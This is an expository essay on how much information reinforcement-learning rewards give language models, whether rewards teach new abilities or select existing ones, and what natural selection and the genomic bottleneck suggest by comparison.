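Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million graded attempts supplied at most about 5.3 million bits. Ten trillion tokens of text at 3 bits each would supply nearly six million times as many. R1-Zero still made large gains on AIME with those few million bits, so the number of bits can't directly measure how much a model improves.

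The Oxford essay checks its figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, assuming the model has about $10^{12}$ parameters and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. The parameters take up about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits of memory, or 3 bits per training token. But a parameter can't store as many bits of information as it occupies in memory. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small model to memorise random sequences and measured about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.4 bits per token, which is still 4,000 times the limit per token for a grade on a 10,000-token answer.

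Human comparisons also carry little information. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, even though it yields 36 comparisons. All the rankings together carried at most 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. Disagreement between annotators lowers this further. If an annotator sides with the majority 84% of the time, one vote carries at most 0.37 bits about what the majority prefers.

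A 500-token page of written principles, at 3 bits per token, carries about 1,500 bits, the same as 4,000 of those votes. A model can use the page only if it already understands it, which is why Turing's second channel became practical once models had learned language from text.

### Where a grade teaches least

A grade carries a full bit only when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. If it passes with probability $p$, the average information in the grade is the entropy

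$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The table compares this with a demonstration, for a question with a single right answer to which the model gives probability $p$.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits in a demonstration | Average bits in a grade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

The 10% row describes the half-trained model from earlier, which had a one in ten chance of answering "It is Paris". In the 1% row, 100 attempts yield about 8 bits in total, with 6.6 from the one success and the rest from the 99 failures.

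Learning from grades is therefore slowest at the start, when the model has the most to learn. An untrained model picking one token at random begins in the bottom row. To reach the top row, it has to pass through success rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, where almost every attempt fails, as expected. If each tenfold improvement takes about as much computing as the last, as power-law scaling would suggest, most of the training happens where grades carry almost no information. With prediction, a model learns the most from each token early on, when it knows little.

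GRPO has the same weakness in practice. With 16 attempts at a problem and a 1% success rate, all 16 fail about 85% of the time, and the model doesn't change. Grades also carry little information when the model nearly always succeeds. At a 99% pass rate, each attempt again provides only 0.08 bits, so it takes many attempts to turn a fairly reliable model into one that hardly ever fails.

### Attempts to get more from each attempt

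This suggests training on problems the model solves about half the time. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on small models. At each step, the system predicted the model's chance of solving each of 24 problems, based on the model's internal state after reading the question. It then trained the model on the six problems with predicted chances closest to 50%, plus two picked at random. With the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on one model and 0.8 on another.

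Those gains are small, and ordinary GRPO came within half a point of them when the researchers doubled its initial learning rate. The shape of $H(p)$ may explain why. A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time already gives 0.81 bits, so raising its success rate to 50% adds only 0.19 bits. Most of the information loss is at very low and very high success rates.

Singh and colleagues also tried scoring the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. They cut each solution at five points and had the model write four continuations from each. The share that ended correctly showed whether the solution was on track, and each step earned credit for raising that share. After the same number of updates, this method scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO.

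But the continuations used 91% of the generated tokens. On the same token budget, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates, while the step-by-step method made 50 and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. The method gets its extra information by collecting up to 20 more grades per solution, and the model has to write a continuation for each one. A stronger teacher model, as in on-policy distillation, can score every token in one pass, but the developer must have one.

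### How small an update can be

If rewards carry so little information, the change they make to a model should fit in very little space. One way to test this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million numbers. The smallest standard adapter, of rank 1, learns one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each and adds their product to the grid, so it trains only 8,192 numbers.

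Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 competition maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, one per attempt. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters did as well as fine-tuning the whole model. It could store about 6 million bits, assuming 2 bits per parameter, which is roughly what Tan and colleagues measured for rank-1 adapters on other models. When the adapters learned from demonstrations instead, the smaller ones kept up for a while and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

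*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its adapter, TinyLoRA, trains a short list of numbers that many parts of the model can share. Each number sets the strength of a fixed, random change to the model. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the whole update is 26 bytes. Trained on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, with these 13 numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with imitation. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%.

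The size of this improvement depends on the untrained model's score, for which the paper gives two figures. The figure in the text is 76%, but a results table lists 88.2% and shows 76.0% for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The 13 numbers added 15 points if the model started at 76%, but about 3 if it started at 88.2%, in which case imitation made the model worse. The table takes its starting scores from another study, so a difference in testing could also explain the discrepancy.

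The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 numbers on difficult competition maths raised the model's average score on six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. They tested only maths, and Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to do equally well.

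Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the size of the update that reinforcement learning makes to a model in four fields. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in each field, using about 102,000 graded attempts. They then used on-policy distillation to transfer each result to a copy of the model with a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 numbers, and rounded every number to one of five values. The compressed updates ranged from about 3,400 bits for programming to 8,000 bits for database queries, and kept 84% to 97% of the performance.

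An update this small can't hold many memorised answers. If it takes $C$ bits and the training problems are a random sample of $m$, then with 95% confidence accuracy on new problems of the same kind is lower by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

plus some smaller terms. In maths, $C$ was 7,726 and $m$ was 456,285, which gives 7.7 percentage points. The model had therefore learned something that works on new problems.

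Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning suits tiny updates because a grade depends only on what matters, while a model that imitates a demonstration has to store its useful and useless parts alike. Zhu and colleagues' experiments complicate this explanation, because on-policy distillation got about 10% more reward than direct reinforcement learning at the same tiny update size, even though it scores every token. Both of those methods train the model on its own attempts, whereas imitation in the 13-parameter experiment used solutions from elsewhere. Where the training examples come from may matter as much as how sparse the signal is.

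To compare what imitation and GRPO store, Tan and colleagues used each to train the same adapter on three-digit addition. Both versions reached about 94% accuracy, but the imitation version had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO version about 57.

They also planted random two-digit codes that appeared only as answers to questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" Imitation stored 92% of the information in these codes and GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training data, the model guessed it at most 10 times in 1,536 attempts, so, like the child with the poem, it was almost always just marked wrong. On the additions, it already gave the right answer 77% of the time, and rewarding a right answer strengthens the whole answer. Rewards carry little information, but this is a severe limit mainly for answers that the model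 rarely produces.

### Bits about the goal and bits about wording

Some bits are more useful than others, and a bit count doesn't measure the difference. A worked solution of 300 tokens might carry half a bit per token, or 150 bits in total. Perhaps 5 of those concern the step the model would have got wrong. The rest reflect choices of wording and notation, such as whether the author wrote "so" or "therefore", or called the unknown $x$ or $n$. Training the model to copy the solution adjusts it to all 150. A grade carries at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the answer was right.

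Pretraining supplies an enormous number of bits about a goal that only partly overlaps with what developers want, while reinforcement learning supplies very few bits about what they do want. Morris and colleagues note that a model's own attempts contain nothing useful for the task until they are graded. Over many graded attempts, the features that correlate with success accumulate and the rest cancel out.

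The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay partly anticipates this reply, noting that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always relevant to a task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little. It also notes that its figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either signal. A score for partial success could raise the limit for reinforcement. In theory, a 32-bit score carries up to 32 bits, but according to the essay, a model could probably extract only a few useful ones.

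The reply explains how a few bits can have a large effect, but it understates how noisy grades are. A single grade doesn't identify which tokens in an answer were responsible for the result, and the grader may be wrong.

A few bits can have a large effect when they select among approaches the model already has. If a model has 1,024 ways of approaching maths problems and one is much better than the rest, ten bits are enough to pick it out. The rewards may not even need to depend on which answers are right. When Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to a partly trained model in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, its accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs.

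### Learning from nothing

The case against rewards is strongest for an untrained language model. If it chooses each token at random from 100,000, it will write the three tokens of "It is Paris" on average once in $10^{15}$ attempts. A developer could reward partial answers, but each pass-or-fail grade would still convey at most about one bit, so such grades alone are not a practical way to teach a model grammar, facts and skills.

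Learning everything from rewards may still be possible in narrower settings. A system that plays Go against a copy of itself wins about half its games even as a beginner, so each result carries nearly one bit of information. It also has to learn only one game, with fixed rules.

The Oxford essay suggests that the shortage of information may mainly limit the breadth of what a system learns. It notes that DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at the games they practised, but that training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of topics that developers never had in mind. The essay therefore suggests that reinforcement learning will probably bring deep improvements in the areas developers choose and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

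Zhu and colleagues tested each compressed model in the three fields it hadn't trained on. In nine of the twelve combinations, the accuracy they could guarantee was higher than the original model's measured accuracy. Training on maths helped in all three other fields, but training on database queries made maths worse. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In general knowledge, for example, an answer counted only if the model put it in a box, which the maths training had taught it to do. A few thousand bits learned in one field can therefore raise accuracy in others, though the model may not reason better there.

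The limit on information rules out much less for a model that has already learned from text. An update of 3,400 bits is about as long as a short paragraph. A paragraph of that length could either remind someone to check their work or describe a method they have never seen. The small updates in these experiments also don't set a maximum on how large an update can be. R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits come to about 660 kilobytes, enough for a fairly long book in plain text.

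## Does reward teach new abilities or select existing ones?

Researchers test whether rewards taught a model something new by giving the version from before training with rewards more attempts at each problem. If that version sometimes solves a problem, the rewards probably made an existing ability more reliable. If it never does, they may have taught the model a new ability.

### Many attempts at one problem

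Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time it tries, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model finds an answer in 1% of its attempts, the probability that it finds the answer at least once in 256 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%. The probability falls to 2.5% for an answer that it finds once in 10,000 attempts.

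Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model can lead on pass@1 and trail on pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Training has made the model much better for someone who asks each question once, but worse for someone who can ask 256 times and recognise a right answer, because the model now almost never solves problem B.

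### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after training with automatic checks, on maths, programming and problems with pictures. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better on single attempts, but the earlier versions overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

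On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the model trained with rewards solved. On two problems that the researchers examined closely, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 kept solving clearly more problems than its base model as $k$ grew. Yue and colleagues therefore conclude that imitating a stronger teacher added new ways of reasoning, but the rewards they tested did not.

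Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of the problems at least once in 256 tries. A base model also benefits more from luck because its answers vary more. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The researchers checked only a handful of AIME problems and found sound reasoning in five of the six clear cases. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where luck is a less likely explanation because guesswork can hardly produce a program that passes every test.

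Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, selected 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen maths model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before the training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and about a quarter of its individual attempts succeeded.

### Borrowing the trained model's words

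Pass@k shows that a base model can reach an answer, but not what the rewards changed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for that change within the answers in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they generated answers with the base model and compared its most likely next token with the trained model's at each step. Wherever the two differed, they used the trained model's token and let the base model continue from there.

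The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. Borrowing the other model's tokens at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 109%. The table shows this result and several interventions that take less compute.

| Who writes the answer | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
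| The same, with the base model's own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The trained model started nearly all its answers with "Alright", and making the base model start with the same word recovered 35% of the gain. The word may signal a text in which somebody works through a problem at length, and a model can learn that such texts exist without any reward.

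The rest was harder to reproduce. Inserting the word "Wait" more than halved the base model's accuracy, even though the trained model wrote it about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Success depended on making the right change at the right place. In the successful answers to the hardest problems, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and very few were words such as "Wait".

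The base model's own confidence didn't supply that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling, which makes a model produce whole answers that it already rates as likely more often. This recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain in three pairs of models on MATH-500, but gave no consistent benefit on AIME, which is harder. If rewards only made a model's likely answers more frequent, power sampling should have worked better.

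Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, defend the selection view more strongly. In four pairs of models, they found that reinforcement learning had changed which token was most probable at 1% to 3% of positions, or 4% in the most affected pair. The new top token was typically the base model's second most probable and almost never ranked outside its top five. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever they disagreed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This result was guaranteed, because both models always output their most probable token in this test, so the replacements had to reproduce the trained model's answer word for word.

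The researchers also found that random substitutes from the base model's top 20 tokens didn't help, and that the places that matter are largely predictable, because they are where the base model is unsure what to write next. They used this predictability to train models without the usual loop of repeated attempts and updates. They collected a few hundred of the base model's own attempts, then adjusted the model only at the uncertain positions, making tokens that had led to right answers more likely and those that had led to wrong answers less likely. On six maths tests, this matched or beat full reinforcement learning at roughly a thousandth of the cost. The method still needs an answer key to sort the attempts, so it doesn't replace the reward.

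These researchers call such changes "sparse", but the word can mislead. Four per cent of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Similarly, an average student might consider each word of a good proof at the point where it appears, yet may still be unable to write the whole proof.

The combined writer in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also solved more AIME problems at $k = 256$ than either model alone. It solved 67.5%, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model just misses significance. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be a side effect of this kind of training that developers could avoid while keeping most of the gain. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't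 prove that the rewards created solutions the base model lacked.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to be correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model whose pretraining had concentrated on maths. The model initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500. They trained copies of it in the same way but with different rewards.

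| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding one model's answers at random improved it almost three-quarters as much as rewarding its correct answers. But OLMo2 7B improved only with rewards for correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only with rewards that carried some information about which answers were correct.

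The researchers traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it could not run, and predicting the output. Before the reward training, 65% of its answers contained code. It got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the answers without code. After training with rewards decided by coin flips, 96% of its answers contained code. Making the original model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without further training. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 22 points, because Llama lacked this skill.

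Correct rewards also made the code more common at first. It later became rarer as the model got better at reasoning in words, and Shao and colleagues take this shift as a sign of real learning. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that correct rewards similarly led a related model to make more use of the approaches that already succeeded most often, across several areas of maths.

GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, so random rewards push every habit up and down equally often. Yet they can still favour some habits over others. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which caps how far a token's probability can grow before the model makes fresh attempts. With a cap of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tended to do.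 When they removed the cap, scores drifted up or down by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They calculate that clipping is too weak to teach anything directly. It makes a model's output less varied, but that alone doesn't raise accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which doesn't fit the idea that only Qwen's maths models benefit. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that misleading rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of logic task.

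Qwen may also have improved because it had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes its gains to test problems in its pretraining data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers inside the model that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. On AIME 2024, rewarding answers by coin flip and rewarding wrong answers each raised the score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model was trained, rewards not based on correct or majority answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

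The starting score may have been too low as well. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, compare their trained models with baseline scores lower than the original models get in standard tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), putting a single solved example in the prompt raised the same Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. This beat training with coin-flip rewards, though training on the example did better still. A large gain by this model on this test is therefore poor evidence that a reward taught it anything.

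### Evidence that rewards can add something

Rewards can only strengthen behavior that a model already produces at least occasionally. They can still lead to new abilities, because improvements on individual steps multiply. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about 6 times in a million attempts, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (its pass@256) is 0.15%. Now suppose rewards on one-step problems raise its success rate on each step to 90%. The model then solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time, although it never received a reward for solving a ten-step problem.

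Some researchers believe they have seen reinforcement learning teach new abilities. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn new skills by composing old ones, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the work on this question. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves.

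Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to push that range outward on purpose. Because GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails, the hardest problems drop out of training. The researchers ran three rounds of the following:

- The model made 256 attempts at each problem, which showed what it could and couldn't reach.
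- A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the model learned to copy them.
- Ordinary GRPO followed, on problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 points with plain GRPO. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH-500, pass@256 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after plain GRPO and 88.0% after training with the curriculum.

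The copied solutions make it hard to credit this improvement to rewards alone, since copying a stronger teacher widened a model's range in Yue and colleagues' experiment. Some of the starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B initially solved 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems given 256 attempts at each, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 20.8% for the base version of that model in single attempts. Part of the improvement may have come from fixing whatever kept the model from showing what it could do. Plain GRPO raised Cai and colleagues' 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did, so plain rewards don't always leave pass@256 unchanged.

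Du and colleagues separated the two kinds of gain more carefully by grading each answer twice. The strict grade counted a right answer only if it was inside the markers required for the reward, while the lenient grade counted it in any format. In a short run, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned mainly where to put its answer, as strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% but lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

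The researchers produced the same effect without any reward. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into recognisable components, and found that training had strengthened components for layout, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. When they strengthened these components by hand in the original model, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%.

Another two thousand steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain. Other components seemed to do the arithmetic itself. Switching them off in a trained model cut its lenient accuracy on school maths from 35.8% to 24.2%, but turning them up in the original model recovered only a small part of what training had added. The gain in reasoning was modest, and chance may account for some of it because the test was small. Still, it suggests that a short experiment can detect the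 improvement in formatting but miss a later one in reasoning.

Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on school maths from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% achieved with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%.

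### Small experiments and long-open conjectures

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on maths problems that people had already solved. The training runs were also short. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model made about 470,000 graded attempts, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues found that more attempts per problem during training improved pass@k slightly, and they left open whether a model trained on a much larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. Their findings apply to the methods and model sizes they tested and may not carry over to the largest systems.

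Those systems now solve open problems, which a test with an answer key can't measure. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, a system that the startup Physical Superintelligence built around an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

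Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have copied them. Repeated sampling from a base model would also have been very unlikely to produce them. If a proof depends on 100 choices and a base model gets each one right half the time, about one attempt in $10^{30}$ gets them all right.

This is strong evidence that training and search together can go far beyond what a base model would ever write unaided, but much weaker evidence about rewards in particular. The companies haven't published how they trained these models, and much of the improvement may come from better pretraining, imitation of specialised models, or days of computing spent trying ideas and discarding those that failed. To measure what reinforcement learning added, someone would have to test the same base model with the same tools and time but without it.

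### When selecting amounts to teaching

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability. In that sense a base model already contains every proof, just as a random typist would eventually produce every proof. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if the number of attempts, $k$, were astronomically large, so they limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts.

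Whether the model already had an ability depends on that limit. With answers of up to 8,192 tokens, 256 attempts take at most about 2 million tokens, which is cheap. A solution that appears once in a million attempts would take about 8 billion tokens to find, which a company might pay for if the problem mattered enough. No one could generate enough tokens to find a solution that appears once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If training makes such a solution common, one can still call the change selection, because training only moved probability from some texts to others. But training also taught the model the task in the ordinary sense, since the model couldn't do it before and can now.

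The same update can count as teaching a new ability or selecting an existing one, depending on the task. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 90% made an existing skill more reliable on one-step problems, but it also created an ability to solve ten-step problems, which the model would almost never have solved in 256 attempts before the update.

It also matters whether right answers can be checked. A proof checker can pick out a valid proof among 256 attempts, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time is already useful to a mathematician who can run it hundreds of times. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction reads one answer and usually can't tell whether it's right. For that person, a model that is right 1% of the time effectively lacks the ability, and training that raises the figure to 90% provides nearly all of the value.

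## What does evolution show about where competence comes from?

Natural selection, like reward, can act only on variants that already exist, and it works without demonstrations or corrections. An animal's whole life yields one result, the number of offspring that survive to breed, and that number isn't enough to determine which genes or actions were responsible. Yet this process produced eyes, wings and brains that can learn.

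### How much a population can gain in a generation

Selection puts information into genomes in the sense that a biologist can learn about an environment by examining the organisms that live there (Peck, 2025, *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*). A thick coat, for example, suggests cold winters.

An old argument holds that this information builds up slowly. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive. Selecting one child in eight takes three bits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, puts the general limit at about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation for $N$ offspring per couple.

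The physicist David MacKay challenged this in *Rate of Information Acquisition by a Species Subjected to Natural Selection* (1999). In his model a genome has $G$ positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation the population doubles, then the less fit half dies.

If a genome has $G = 10{,}000$ positions filled at random, the average organism has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2 = 50$. Removing the lower half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 positions. Each of the survivors' children mixes material from two parents, which restores most of the variety that selection removed, so the next generation can gain nearly as much. In a large population, nearly every position is good after about 250 generations.

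Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent apart from mutations. Selection soon uses up the initial variety, because the survivors all descend from a few ancestors. MacKay found that the population then gains at most about one bit per generation, so gaining 5,000 missing positions takes thousands of generations. Good mutations in separate families compete with each other, whereas sex can combine them in one descendant.

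*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same comparison and adds that sex also helps a species keep what it has gained. If each position mutates with probability $\mu$, selection can maintain about $1/\mu$ positions without sex and up to $1/\mu^2$ with it. At one mutation per 10,000 copies, those limits are 10,000 and 100 million positions. An addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that a simulation with sexual reproduction didn't match the post's argument, and that a second version produced the same $1/\mu^2$ rule.

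Worden rejects MacKay's result for two reasons. One is that MacKay counts good positions instead of information that shows up in an organism's traits. By Worden's measure, a species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue gains one bit. But if each of MacKay's positions affected a visible trait, the same measure would give 10,000 bits in about 250 generations, or 40 per generation, so this objection doesn't show that the old limit holds.

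His other, stronger objection is that MacKay assumes the effects of genes add up. If one enzyme in a chain of reactions fails, the whole chain stops, and an eye or a brain likewise needs many parts that fit together. The additive model is more realistic for a trait such as height, which depends on thousands of genetic variants with small effects. Selection may therefore adjust a working design much faster than it can produce a new one.

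Worden expects the design of the human brain to gain less than one bit of information per generation. With generations of 25 years, that comes to less than 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, over the past two million years.

### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. It takes 37 bits to specify which of about $10^{11}$ neurons a synapse connects to, so a complete wiring list for the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses would need $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

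The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). A small roundworm doesn't have this problem. Listing the roughly 7,000 connections between its 302 neurons takes about 63,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million bits. A human genome can't list every connection, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, and development applies each rule many times.

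Zador argued that these rules explain most animal behaviour and that clever learning explains much less. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the similar example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error (interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, 2025).

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). Their "genome" was a small network that took the identities of two neurons in a larger network and returned the strength of the connection between them. The small network could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the list of connections it replaced. Before any training, the larger network it generated sometimes performed almost as well as a fully trained one. The small network had little room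 to store details peculiar to one training set, and the compression also helped the larger network learn new tasks on complex problems, though not on simple ones.

Both networks learned by gradient descent, so the experiment shows that a small genome can encode a competence, but not that selection could find such a genome. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019), Gaier and Ha used evolutionary search to choose only a network's wiring, and gave every connection the same strength. Some of the resulting networks could do simple control tasks without learning any connection strengths, so selection on wiring alone can produce at least modest competence.

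### How learning helps selection

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan studied an extreme case in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). An organism has 20 genes, each of which sets one connection in its brain. Only one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations is useful, and an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none. With 1,000 organisms per generation, all with random genes, the useful combination would appear about once in a thousand generations, and mating would then break it up.

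Hinton and Nowlan added a third variant of each gene, which leaves the connection open. At the start, a gene is correct with probability 25%, wrong with probability 25% and open with probability 50%. During its life, an organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections, and stops if it finds the useful combination. Its fitness, which determines its chances of mating, is

$$1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

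where $n$ is the number of trials it has left.

| Wrong genes | Open genes | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| one or more | any number | 1.0 |
| none | 15 | 1.3 |
| none | 10 | 7.9 |
| none | 5 | 19.4 |
| none | 0 | 20.0 |

Without learning, all but one of the million combinations have the same fitness. With learning, an organism that is partly right does better than one that isn't, so selection can improve the genes gradually. In the first generation, about three organisms in 1,000 have no wrong genes, and each of those has roughly an 18% chance of finding the right combination. At that rate, the population would produce about one success every two generations, compared with one every thousand generations without learning.

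In the simulation, wrong genes almost disappeared within 50 generations, but many open ones remained. The open genes may have persisted because learning fills them in quickly, so replacing the last five with correct ones raises fitness by only 3% (see the table). The organisms don't pass on anything they learn, so each child has to search again. Biologists call this influence of learning on inheritance the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

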